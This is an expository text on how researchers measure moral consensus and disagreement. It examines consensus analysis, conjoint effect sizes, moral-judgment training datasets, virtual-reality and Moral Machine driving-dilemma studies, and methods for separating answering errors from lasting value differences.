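Suppose the first and second person give the same answer to 74% of questions, the first and third to 70%, and the second and third to 65%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The first person's competence is $\sqrt{0.48\times0.40/0.30}=0.8$, and the other two come out at 0.6 and 0.5. The analyst has estimated how much each person knows without seeing an answer key. The analyst then reconstructs the key by combining everyone's answers, giving more weight to the more competent people.

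With only three people, some set of competences will usually fit the matching rates. Ten people form 45 pairs, so ten competences have to explain 45 matching rates, and they won't fit if the group doesn't share one key. Analysts use factor analysis to find the smallest number of underlying patterns that reproduce the matching rates. By convention, they accept a shared key if the first pattern accounts for at least three times as much as the second and nobody has a negative competence. The second condition is needed because a single pattern would also fit perfectly if two camps gave opposite answers to every question, with positive competences in one camp and negative ones in the other.

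For moral questions, the test's main weakness is how it treats a small minority. Suppose 18 people share one set of views and two share another, and the two sets agree on half of the questions. Everyone has a competence of 0.8 relative to their own group's answers. The first pattern accounts for nine times as much as the second, so the group comfortably passes. Measured against the majority's answers, the two dissenters get a competence of about 0, the same as someone guessing every answer. Yet they match each other on 82% of questions, while two guessers would match on about half. An analyst who looks only at the competences would discard the answers of two people with settled views.

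### The average marginal component effect

In large choice surveys, options differ in many ways at once. Excluding one entirely random scenario per session, the Moral Machine could generate about 26 million distinct crash scenarios, so a list of the majority share for each would be too long to read. Analysts instead report an effect for each feature, usually the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014).

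*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes and the others stay the same. In symbols,

$$\text{AMCE}=\sum_{a}\left[\bar Y(\ell,a)-\bar Y(\ell_0,a)\right]\pi(a)$$

where $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ are the two values of the feature, such as young and old, and $a$ is a combination of all the other features. $\bar Y$ is the share of choices that an option with those features wins, averaged over respondents and competing options, and $\pi(a)$ is how often the combination occurs.

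Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine Experiment* an effect of 0.49 for sparing the young over the elderly, one of the three strongest preferences they found. Every scenario about age has a younger side and an older side, so the percentages of choices that spared each side must add up to 100. If they differ by 49 points, the young were spared in about 75% of choices and the elderly in about 25%. Even a preference this strong leaves a large minority of choices on the other side.

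In other surveys, an AMCE of 0.5 can mean something very different. A computer often draws each option independently, so half of the pairs match on a feature with two equally common values. Suppose everyone in such a survey picks the younger patient whenever the ages differ. A young patient is then chosen every time against an old one and, on average, half the time against another young one, or 75% of the time overall. An old patient is chosen 25% of the time, so the AMCE is 0.5 even though nobody disagrees about age.

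Some researchers report *marginal means* alongside or instead of AMCEs. A marginal mean is how often people choose an option with a given feature when it is offered. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 14,239 people compared proposals for regulating AI, reports marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in the supplement. A reader who sees marginal means of 75% and 25% is less likely to overlook the minority than one who sees an AMCE of 0.5, but still needs to know how often the options matched on that feature.

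### When the effect and the majority point in opposite directions

An AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the AMCE can therefore be positive for a feature most people dislike, or negative for one most people like.

A small example has five respondents and four kidney patients. Each patient has waited a long or a short time and either has a child or doesn't. Three respondents care most about whether a patient has a child and use waiting time only to break ties, in favor of the longer wait. The other two always choose the patient with the shorter wait and use having a child to break ties. Each patient is compared with one drawn at random from the same four, and wins half of the comparisons with an identical patient. The table gives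 each patient's rank and percentage of wins.

| Patient | Three respondents | Two respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Long wait, child | 1st, 87.5% | 3rd, 37.5% |
| Short wait, child | 2nd, 62.5% | 1st, 87.5% |
| Long wait, no child | 3rd, 37.5% | 4th, 12.5% |
| Short wait, no child | 4th, 12.5% | 2nd, 62.5% |

Among the three, patients with a long wait win 62.5% of the time and those with a short wait 37.5%, a difference of +0.25. Among the other two, the figures are 25% and 75%, a difference of −0.50. The average over all five respondents is (3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.50)/5 = −0.05. The survey result would be a slight preference for the shorter wait, although three of the five respondents would favor the longer wait between two patients who are otherwise alike.

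Like a pooled ranking, the AMCE depends on which options the survey includes. If all the patients had a child, waiting time would decide every contest between different patients, and the AMCE would be +0.10.

The AMCE still correctly measures how a feature affects shares of choices. In the original survey, a longer wait lowers a patient's chance of being picked, because the three respondents who favor longer waits usually decide on other grounds. In *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, Ganter (2021) distinguishes between using these surveys to describe people's preferences and using them to estimate a feature's causal effect on choices. A political scientist who wants to know how a candidate's age affects her vote share needs the causal effect. Someone who programs a machine to favor patients with a shorter wait because the AMCE is negative has mistaken a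 causal effect for a description of people's preferences.

Estimating an effect for each respondent would avoid the confusion. In the example, the analyst would see three effects of +0.25 and two of −0.50. *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* estimates individual effects to examine how preferences are distributed, and recommends some changes to the survey design.

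### A precise estimate is not a consensus

The *standard error* of an estimate indicates how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the survey with new respondents from the same population. For the Moral Machine's age effect, it is 0.0008, based on 35.2 million observations. The share of choices favoring the young is therefore between 74.4% and 74.6%, provided the respondents come from the population of interest. Four times as many observations would halve the standard error, but about a quarter of the choices would still favor the elderly.

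A small survey can also show strong agreement without measuring it precisely. If 19 out of 20 ethicists give the same answer, the majority share in the sample is 95%, but the share among all ethicists could plausibly be as low as 75%. Reports of large surveys often show tiny error bars, or omit them because they would be too small to see, and readers can easily mistake this for unanimity.

### From thresholds to training labels

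Anyone who trains a model on moral judgments has to decide how to handle scenarios people disagree about. Two datasets from 2021 reflect opposite choices, though both draw on the same Reddit forum, where people describe a conflict and readers say who was in the wrong.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples, for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They took some of the dataset's longer stories from the forum and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also removed examples from other parts of the dataset when annotators disagreed. Each remaining example has one label, which the model learns as the right answer.

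Lourie, Le Bras and Choi kept the disagreement in *Scruples*, which contains 625,000 judgments on 32,000 anecdotes. A story that divides readers 60–40 would be missing from ETHICS, but *Scruples* records the 60 and the 40. A model can learn from such a record by minimizing

$$-\sum_k q_k\ln p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of people who gave verdict $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. The minimum is where $p_k=q_k$, so the model learns to predict 60% and 40%. A single label would push it towards 100% and 0%. Lourie and colleagues also take the number of votes into account, since 600 out of 1,000 is much better evidence of a 60–40 split than three out of five. And they estimate the best score any model could achieve, because even a perfect model can match only 60% of individual verdicts on such a story.

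Filtering removes badly worded scenarios and careless labels, and it gives a fair test of whether a model has learned what almost everyone accepts. But the model never learns how contested cases differ from settled ones. It is also tested only on easy cases, so a model that scores 95% may do no better than chance on the excluded cases.

Small panels make the agreement filter less reliable than it looks. Suppose a dataset starts with 800 scenarios on which 95% of people agree and 200 on which people split evenly. Five annotators judge each scenario, and the researchers keep those on which at least four give the same answer. About 782 of the agreed scenarios pass, but so do 75 of the evenly split ones. A new panel would be equally likely to give either label on these 75, which make up nearly 9% of the finished dataset. If the researchers require all five annotators to agree, only about 13 of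 the split scenarios pass, but the filter also removes about 181 scenarios on which almost everyone agrees.

More recent datasets differ in the same way. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, pairs 1,618 real dilemmas with the full distribution of people's verdicts and their written reasons. It reports that language models reproduce human judgments well only when people largely agree, and do worse as disagreement increases. A test set without contested items would not have shown this pattern. By contrast, the 2026 study of memory-aware reward models kept only strong preferences for its tests.

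A dataset that records only the distribution of votes leaves out who cast each one. In the 2025 edition of Learning With Disagreements, a competition on language tasks such as detecting irony, entrants predicted the distribution of labels in one part and each annotator's label in the other. The second part is possible only if the dataset links each label to its annotator.

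## How well one scale fits many people's choices in driving dilemmas

The simplest unified model for a car that cannot avoid a crash is a list that gives every possible victim a number. The car hits the victim with the lower number. Such a list can represent many people's choices only if they rank the victims in roughly the same order. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, tested how well a single list predicts the choices of a group of drivers.

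### A virtual road with two obstacles

The participants were 105 people, mostly university students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each drove a virtual car on a suburban road until two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane. Drivers could not brake, but they could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 meters before impact. Just before the collision, the scene froze and the screen went black.

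The 17 obstacles were objects, animals, people, and groups of people and animals. In some trials one lane was empty. Drivers had four seconds to choose in one block of nine trials and one second in another. Each obstacle normally appeared once per block.

Sütfeld and colleagues pooled the choices, 909 at each speed, and fitted three logistic models. The *pairing model* has a separate number for each of the 153 pairs of obstacles, counting the empty lane as an eighteenth obstacle. The *obstacle model* has one number per obstacle, which they call its value of life. The *category model*, which they call the cluster model, has only five numbers, one each for the empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups. A computer formed these categories by grouping obstacles that drivers spared about equally often when they had four seconds to choose. All three models also allow for any preference for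 the left or right lane and any tendency to stay in the starting lane.

They fitted each model to nine tenths of the choices, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every choice.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Accuracy, 4 seconds | Accuracy, 1 second | BIC, 4 seconds | BIC, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% | 1,349 | 1,564 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% | 557 | 771 |
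| Category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% | 497 | 691 |

The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) rewards a model for fitting the data and charges it for every number it uses:

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters in the model, $n$ is the number of choices, and $L$ is the probability the model assigns to the choices people made. A lower score is better. With 909 choices, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 6.8 to the score.

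Because the obstacle model did better than the pairing model, Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that a single scale captures such decisions adequately. The comparison is a weak test because the pairing model estimated each pair from about six choices, so it would have done worse even if people's values departed somewhat from a single scale.

The pairing model also produced a circle. When drivers had four seconds to choose, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat, which no list of values can reproduce. This could happen even if no driver had circular preferences. A driver who meets the goat only once in a block cannot compare it with both other animals, so the three comparisons came from different people, whose rankings may have differed. Chance could also have produced the circle. If drivers cared equally about all three animals and a coin toss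 decided the majority on each pair, a circle would come up one time in four.

### Where the accuracy comes from

The category model gives a boy and a grown man the same value, so it contains no information about how drivers choose between one person and another. When drivers had four seconds to choose, it still predicted 91.2% of their choices, only about four fewer out of 909 than the obstacle model. Almost all of the obstacle model's accuracy therefore comes from preferences between categories, such as sparing people rather than animals or objects.

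When both obstacles belong to the same category, the category model can predict the driver's choice only from the lanes. For drivers with four seconds, the fitted weight of 0.47 implies that they stayed in their lane about 62% of the time when the obstacles had equal value. Without the two lane terms, accuracy falls to 86.4%. Part of the model's accuracy therefore comes from predicting a reluctance to steer rather than a judgment about the victims.

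Sütfeld and colleagues had expected differences within categories to matter, but they dropped that hypothesis because the BIC favored the category model. However, the BIC penalizes extra parameters heavily. The published values imply that the obstacle model's 13 additional parameters improved the fit, measured by $-2\ln L$, by about 29. This is less than the BIC penalty of 89, but more than the improvement of about 13 that 13 useless parameters would produce on average. The data therefore hint at differences within categories. For example, the obstacle model gives a boy a 65.5% chance of being spared when the choice is between him and a man. There are too few choices to measure such differences well, but Sütfeld and colleagues expect them to improve predictions in a larger study.

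There is little evidence on how drivers choose between a man and a woman. The obstacle model gives a man a slightly higher value than a woman and predicts that drivers will sacrifice him 42% of the time. Drivers sacrificed the man in four of the five direct comparisons with four seconds to choose, and in three of the seven with one second. If the true rate is 42%, drivers would sacrifice the man in at least four of five comparisons about one time in ten, so the four-second result neither refutes nor supports the scale.

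### One second to choose

A driver who hits an obstacle when the other lane is empty has almost certainly pressed the wrong key. Drivers did this in 2.8% of such trials when they had four seconds and in 12.0% when they had one. There were about a hundred of these trials at each time limit, so 2.8% is about three mistakes.

Slips like these lower the accuracy of any model. Suppose a slip reverses the choice a driver meant to make. If a model matches a share $a$ of intended choices, and a share $e$ of choices are slips, it matches

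$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

of the recorded ones. With 2.8% slips, the obstacle model's 91.6% implies that it matches about 94% of intended choices. If nothing changed except that slips rose to 12%, its accuracy would drop to about 84%. The actual figure was 80.8%, so slips can explain roughly eight of the eleven points lost. The rest could come from hastier judgments. It could also come from extra slips, since recognizing two obstacles in a second is harder than noticing an empty lane.

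Under time pressure, the gap between the highest and lowest values also shrank by half, and a statistical test supported using separate values for the two speeds (p = 0.037). Slips alone can shrink the gap. If 95% of drivers mean to spare the same victim and 12% of choices are slips, about 84% will spare that victim. The fitted difference in value then shrinks from 3 to 1.7, although nobody's values have changed. Sütfeld and colleagues concede they cannot tell whether slips explain the whole effect.

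They conclude that a program could often decide better than a person, because drivers in real emergencies usually have less than a second to decide. This is a good argument where mistakes are concerned, since a program will not accidentally steer into an obstacle when the next lane is free. It does not settle whose values the program should use.

### "Consistent results across subjects"

Sütfeld and colleagues write in their abstract that virtual reality delivers "consistent results across subjects". This is right in the sense that most drivers made the same choice on most pairs. Otherwise a pooled model, which makes the same prediction for everyone, could not have been correct 92% of the time.

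But the study did not analyze differences between drivers. The model mispredicted about one choice in twelve. Those errors may be spread evenly across drivers, or most may come from a few drivers who often departed from the common scale. Each driver made only nine choices at each speed, too few to fit a separate model to each driver and find out.

Sütfeld and colleagues also removed four people from the data. One had partly misunderstood the task. The other three were treated as outliers because they had gone against the model's prediction in more than half of their trials. This makes the claim of consistency partly circular, since these three were removed for disagreeing with the group. Removing them had little effect on accuracy. Even if the obstacle model had missed all 27 of their choices in the four-second trials, it would still have scored about 89%. The removal matters more for the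 question of whether people agree, because these three were the most likely to hold different values. They may have confused the controls or answered at random, or they may have meant their choices, for instance because they would rather save animals than people. A builder would need to know which explanation is right to judge whether everyone accepts the scale.

### Keeling's objection

Even if drivers agreed, that would not settle whether cars should do what drivers do. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a commentary that shares the study's title, argues that nobody can infer how cars ought to act from how people do act. Sütfeld and colleagues could justify that inference by claiming that drivers' snap judgments determine what is right, but then they would have to explain why. Programmers have time to think and drivers in a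 crash do not, so it is reasonable to expect programmers to make better decisions. Keeling suggests that programmers use one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, rather than copy drivers' judgments. He would recommend the same for a car that keeps learning after its release, because a carefully developed theory is a better starting point than a judgment made under pressure.

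His other objection is about *particularism*, the view that no set of general principles settles what is right in every case. He reads Sütfeld and colleagues as inferring particularism from the fact that people's intuitions vary with context, and he doubts that psychological data can support such a conclusion.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, deny that they rely on particularism. They argue that intuitions depend on context, so an experiment about crashes should resemble a crash, whatever the truth about moral principles. They add that the two time limits gave qualitatively similar results, and that "the high consensus among the participants" suggests that the choices were far from arbitrary. They also do not want cars to copy drivers blindly. Anyone can read the values in a logistic model, so lawmakers could remove a factor or place rules above it. They note that philosophers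 do not agree on which theory is best, and that under utilitarianism a car would aim for the cyclist who wears a helmet.

The last point is a real difficulty for Keeling, whose proposal requires someone to choose between theories that conflict. The appeal to consensus is less convincing. Agreement shows that the drivers were not choosing at random, but a group can share a mistake. The drivers mostly agreed on putting people before animals and objects, which fits most moral theories. The experiment has the least evidence on which person to hit, where the theories do conflict. Promising to override the values where necessary also means accepting much of Keeling's point, because the overriding rules need a separate justification.

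Sütfeld and colleagues left open whether people would choose differently with more than four seconds. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, compared limits of 5 and 30 seconds. They asked Americans recruited online whether a self-driving car should kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. With 5 seconds, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, and with 30 seconds 36.5% did, so people agreed less on saving the pedestrian when they had longer to think. Of those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian, 22.8% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 32.4% of those who imagined themselves as the passenger.

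If having more time to think caused the change, snap judgments differ from considered ones by more than random noise, which supports Keeling. However, Frank and colleagues removed 198 of their 807 participants for answering too slowly under time pressure or too quickly without it. People who answered quickly because the choice seemed obvious could therefore stay in the hurried group but not in the unhurried one. If most of them favored the pedestrian, removing them would produce some of the difference even if thinking time had no effect.

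### Strong and weak preferences in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine experiment covers comparisons between people that the virtual-road study could not. Awad and colleagues collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They had a moderate preference for sparing people who were crossing legally. They also favored people of higher status, and had weak preferences for women over men, fit people over large ones, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving.

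Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their patterns were across the nine preferences, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and the fit. Only the preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

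The clusters can make countries look more opposed than they are. Awad and colleagues rescaled each preference before grouping, so a small difference on a weak preference counted as much as a large one on a strong preference. A weaker preference for the young is still a preference for the young. Suppose the effect of age is 0.40 in one country and 0.55 in another. Respondents spare the young in 70% of choices in the first and 77.5% in the second. The countries differ by 7.5 points, but 30% of choices in the first and 22.5% in the second go the other way, so a separate model for every country would leave most of the disagreement in place.

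Awad and colleagues analyzed individual variation using almost half a million respondents who gave their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. None of these characteristics split people into groups with opposite average preferences, and they conclude that individual variation is not essential information for policymakers. But they measured variation between groups, not between individuals. Men and women can both favor the young on average while a quarter of the choices in each group go against the young. A session contains only two dilemmas designed around age, which is too few to identify the people who consistently choose against the young.

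The respondents chose to visit the site, so Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what a society prefers. They find it reassuring that the differences between countries match other research. For example, respondents in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. This match is good evidence that the answers reflect real differences between countries, but weaker evidence of how large the majorities would be in a representative sample.

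Awad and colleagues also compare their survey results with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. The commission agreed that human life comes before animal life, and it left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more. It prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing younger people, one of the three strongest in the survey.

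### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine always makes respondents choose who should die, so they cannot answer that a car should treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose which kind of person a car should kill, while the other could also answer that the car should treat both equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7% of the first group saved women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

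Either figure could be mistaken for a consensus, and a builder who saw only the first would program the car wrongly. The first figure also shows that a large majority can form even when people's preferences are weak. Gender had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine, where the scenarios varied several things at once. Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer.

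A forced choice can be consistent with a preference for equality. Someone can believe that cars should ignore age and still save the child if the only alternative is to save the old man. Their answer to the forced question is then their second choice, after treating everyone equally. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

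The original team argued in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) that the wording had favored equality, because the first two answers mentioned killing and the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection. In their second survey, of 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues note that on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first survey. On the question about obeying the law, 53.1% now preferred to spare the law-abiding.

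Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who, after finishing a session, had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common setting for gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers. It was also the most common for status, although the same users had favored high-status people in their choices. For species, number of lives, age, and obeying the law, most users kept a clear preference.

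The two teams' findings therefore conflict mainly over age. About 80% of the people in Bigman and Gray's first survey wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, while the slider users leaned towards the young. Each method biases the answers. The sliders started at a position estimated from the user's own forced choices, which may have kept people close to those choices. The survey offered equal treatment as an option, which sounds fair but obscures the fact that someone dies. Until a study removes both biases, a builder cannot claim that the public agrees on treating ages equally or on favouring the young.

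### A survey without the easy comparisons

The newest of these studies, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), reports much lower accuracy than the virtual-road study. The researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and kept data from 87. Each person judged 24 written scenarios and either chose one of two actions or declined both. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, legality and environmental damage. A pooled logistic model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing.

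Gros and colleagues deliberately left out the easiest comparisons. In each scenario, either both actions led to at most a minor injury, or both led to a serious injury or death. If one action had killed someone and the other had caused only a scratch, nearly everyone would have chosen the second, and the other features would hardly have mattered. In their full model, a fixed rule picks the less harmful action in such cases.

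The participants also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, far below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, two participants gave the same answer about 64% of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority's answer would be right at most 77% of the time. Disagreement therefore explains much of the low accuracy, but not all. The rest is at least partly due to the model adding up separate weights. Some participants wrote that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them if the victim was a child, and separate weights cannot express that.

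A model's accuracy depends on the mix of scenarios in the test as well as on how much people agree, so the figures of 91.6% and 63.8% do not show that German drivers agree more than Dutch students. Suppose that in a single population 96% of people would save a person over an object, and 60% would save a child over an adult. A model that always predicts the majority's choice scores 89% on a test in which four fifths of the scenarios are of the first kind. The same model, tested on the same population, scores 67% if four fifths are of the second kind.

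It is fairer to compare how close each model comes to the best possible score on its own scenarios. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* does this for the Moral Machine, using a neural network to estimate how well a statistical model can do. In a follow-up, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), the network scored 76.8%, and a model with readable weights scored nearly as high. Like *Scruples*, the follow-up also estimates the best score any model could achieve, here by looking up the majority's answer to each dilemma in a table.

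Noothigattu and colleagues report 98.2% accuracy on Moral Machine data, but this measures how often their averaged model makes the same decision as a vote among all the individual models. It would be just as high if the individual models predicted people's answers badly.

### Where agreement ends

The table compares forced choices with the answers people gave when they could choose equal treatment, either in Bigman and Gray's surveys or on the sliders.

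| Comparison | Forced choice | With equal treatment available |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Strong preference for humans | Strong on the sliders; not in the surveys |
| More or fewer lives | Strong preference for more | More lives in both |
| Young or elderly | About 75% spare the young | Equal in the surveys, young on the sliders |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Moderate preference for legal | Divided in the surveys, legal on the sliders |
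| Higher or lower status | Preference for higher | Equal in both |
| Women or men | Preference for women | Equal in both |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Weak preference for pedestrians | Equal in both |

Only the first two rows show a preference that was strong under every method used to test it. Even these preferences vary in strength between countries, and they cover few of the cases in which one person must die so that another can live.

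People agree that the car should ignore differences in gender and status, but this agreement does not determine where the car should steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that what earlier studies called equality is really *impartiality*, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics do not influence the decision. An impartial car could choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or always stay on course, and different people die under each rule. Paulo and colleagues offered these three rules as alternatives to saving one victim or the other. They found that people preferred impartiality, and that staying on course was the most attractive way to achieve it.

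Other evidence for that rule is mixed. The drivers on the virtual road tended to stay in their lane when they had four seconds and the obstacles were of similar value, but not when they had one second. Frank and colleagues reversed which victim was in the car's path and found no reliable effect on whom people sacrificed. Paulo and colleagues themselves describe a case in which the rule fails. A car is heading for a mother and her child, and it can swerve left and kill only the child or swerve right and kill only the mother. Staying on course treats them impartially but kills both. The car must swerve to save as many lives as possible, but it still needs a rule for choosing the side.

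## Telling answering errors from lasting disagreement in the data

In the Moral Machine, respondents spared the elderly in about a quarter of the choices between young and elderly victims. Some may have meant it, and others may have clicked on the wrong picture. An *error* is an answer that does not express the respondent's own view, because of a slip, a misreading or inattention, for example. A *value difference* is a disagreement that remains when both sides understand the case, share the facts and answer with care. A model builder should correct errors and leave value differences alone, but cannot tell them apart from one answer per person.

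### Checks built into the survey

The simplest check for answering errors is a question with an obvious answer. In each session of their kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues included two scenarios in which a transplant would shorten one patient's life. They discarded all answers from any session in which the respondent failed this check. The check is fair because no plausible moral view recommends giving the kidney to that patient. Excluding people because they disagree with the majority, as the virtual-road study did with three drivers, can remove the dissent that the analyst wants to measure.

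Easy pairs also show how often attentive people answer by mistake. In the second of the two studies, 52 people saw each of three easy pairs up to 20 times and departed from their usual answer between 0.4% and 1.0% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. If errors are equally common on both kinds of pair, they explain only about one percentage point of that 12% to 14%.

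However, some mistakes do not show up on easy pairs. A respondent who overlooks the waiting list will still get an easy pair right because the other features favor the same patient, but the same oversight could change the answer on a hard pair.

After each choice, respondents also saw a window with the name of the patient who was about to get the kidney and a button to go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials for every repeated pair, including the controversial ones. Few answers were therefore slips that people noticed at once, although someone who has stopped reading may click through the window too.

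Rushing doesn't explain much of the instability either, since people took longer over their unstable answers. When Boerstler and colleagues excluded answers given in under three seconds, average stability across all repeated pairs only fell from 93.1% to 93.0%.

### How much of one split is lasting

Boerstler and colleagues label one of their controversial pairs S2C1:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
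|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Patient A received 63.2% of the choices, and average response stability was 85.8%. These two numbers are enough to roughly separate answering errors from lasting disagreement.

Suppose nobody has a lasting view of their own and everyone picks A with a probability of 63.2% each time. Over 20 presentations, a person's more frequent answer would make up about 64% of their answers on average. For someone who completed only five of the ten sessions, the figure would be 66%. The recorded stability is about 20 points higher, so respondents must differ in ways that persist between sessions.

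Now suppose that there are two camps. A share $\pi$ of people prefer A, the rest prefer B, and everyone gives the opposite of their preferred answer with probability $e$. Twenty presentations reveal nearly everyone's usual answer, so $e$ is about 1 − 0.858 = 0.142. The share of choices for A is

$$0.632=\pi(1-e)+(1-\pi)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{0.632-0.142}{1-2\times0.142}\approx0.68$$

The underlying split is about 68 to 32 in favour of patient A, compared with the recorded 63 to 37. Errors pull the recorded shares towards one half because the larger group makes more of them. Errors by people who prefer A take 9.7 percentage points from A's share, while errors by people who prefer B add only 4.5.

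The same calculation for all three controversial pairs gives:

| Pair | Choices for A | Expected stability if everyone shared one tendency | Recorded stability | Split between two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C1 | 63.2% | 64% | 85.8% | 68 to 32 |
| S2C2 | 52.9% | 59% | 86.4% | 54 to 46 |
| S2C3 | 71.9% | 72% | 87.9% | 79 to 21 |

Most of the split over S2C1 is therefore lasting disagreement. Nearly three quarters of the choices for B come from people who prefer B. If we pick two people at random, their recorded answers differ 47% of the time, and without errors they would still differ 43% of the time.

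This calculation assumes that nobody's preference changes during the two weeks, that errors on different occasions are independent, that everyone is equally likely to make them, and that everyone prefers either A or B. The last two assumptions are doubtful. The same averages would result if 46% of people always chose A, 20% always chose B, and 34% had no view and tossed a coin each time.

The two accounts predict different spreads in individual stability scores. If everyone made errors at the same rate, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 8 points over 20 presentations, or 11 over ten. If a third of people answered at random, it would be about 20. The recorded standard deviation is 14.1, so the truth probably lies in between, with some people much less settled than others. The sample of 52 respondents is also small, so the larger camp could plausibly contain anywhere from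 55% to 81% of the population.

A lasting disagreement can also arise because someone keeps making the same mistake. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the example of two people who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly fails to notice it. A respondent to the kidney questions who thought that "years on the waiting list" meant years the patient could still wait would also answer consistently, and the calculation would count their misreading as a moral disagreement.

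### A comparison that seems to point the other way

Boerstler and colleagues also compared models fitted to separate sessions, as the larger kidney study later did. Models fitted to two sessions with the same person gave the same answer for 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. The gap of about six points surprised the researchers, who had expected people to agree with themselves much more than with others.

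The comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. The models compared within one person were each trained on a single session of 60 answers, while the models compared between people were trained on all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Sixty answers are so few that even an artificial respondent that applied one fixed rule without error produced session models that agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

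### Separating people from noise without repeats

Few surveys show anyone the same scenario 20 times. The model that Kim and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine answers can separate lasting differences from noise without repeats. It is a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, in which respondent $i$'s weights $w_i$ come from a bell curve around the group's average weights $w^g$:

$$w_i\sim \text{Normal}(w^g,\Sigma^g)$$

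The diagonal of the matrix $\Sigma^g$ gives the variance between people in the weight they put on each feature, which represents lasting differences. The logistic formula accounts for the remaining variation. The other entries of $\Sigma^g$ show which weights vary together. If people who care about infants also tend to care about pregnant women, a respondent's answers about infants help predict their answers about pregnant women.

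For a single feature, the estimate is roughly a compromise between the person and the group:

$$\hat w_i=\frac{\tau^2\,\hat w_{\text{own}}+s^2\,w^g}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

where $\hat w_{\text{own}}$ is the weight that the person's own answers suggest, $s^2$ is the uncertainty in that figure, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between people. Suppose a respondent's own answers suggest a weight of 2, with $s^2=1$, in a group with an average of 0.5 and $\tau^2=0.25$. The model estimates 0.8. With 16 times as many answers, $s^2$ would fall to about 0.06 and the estimate would rise to 1.7. Until a dissenter has given many answers, the model therefore treats much of the dissent as noise.

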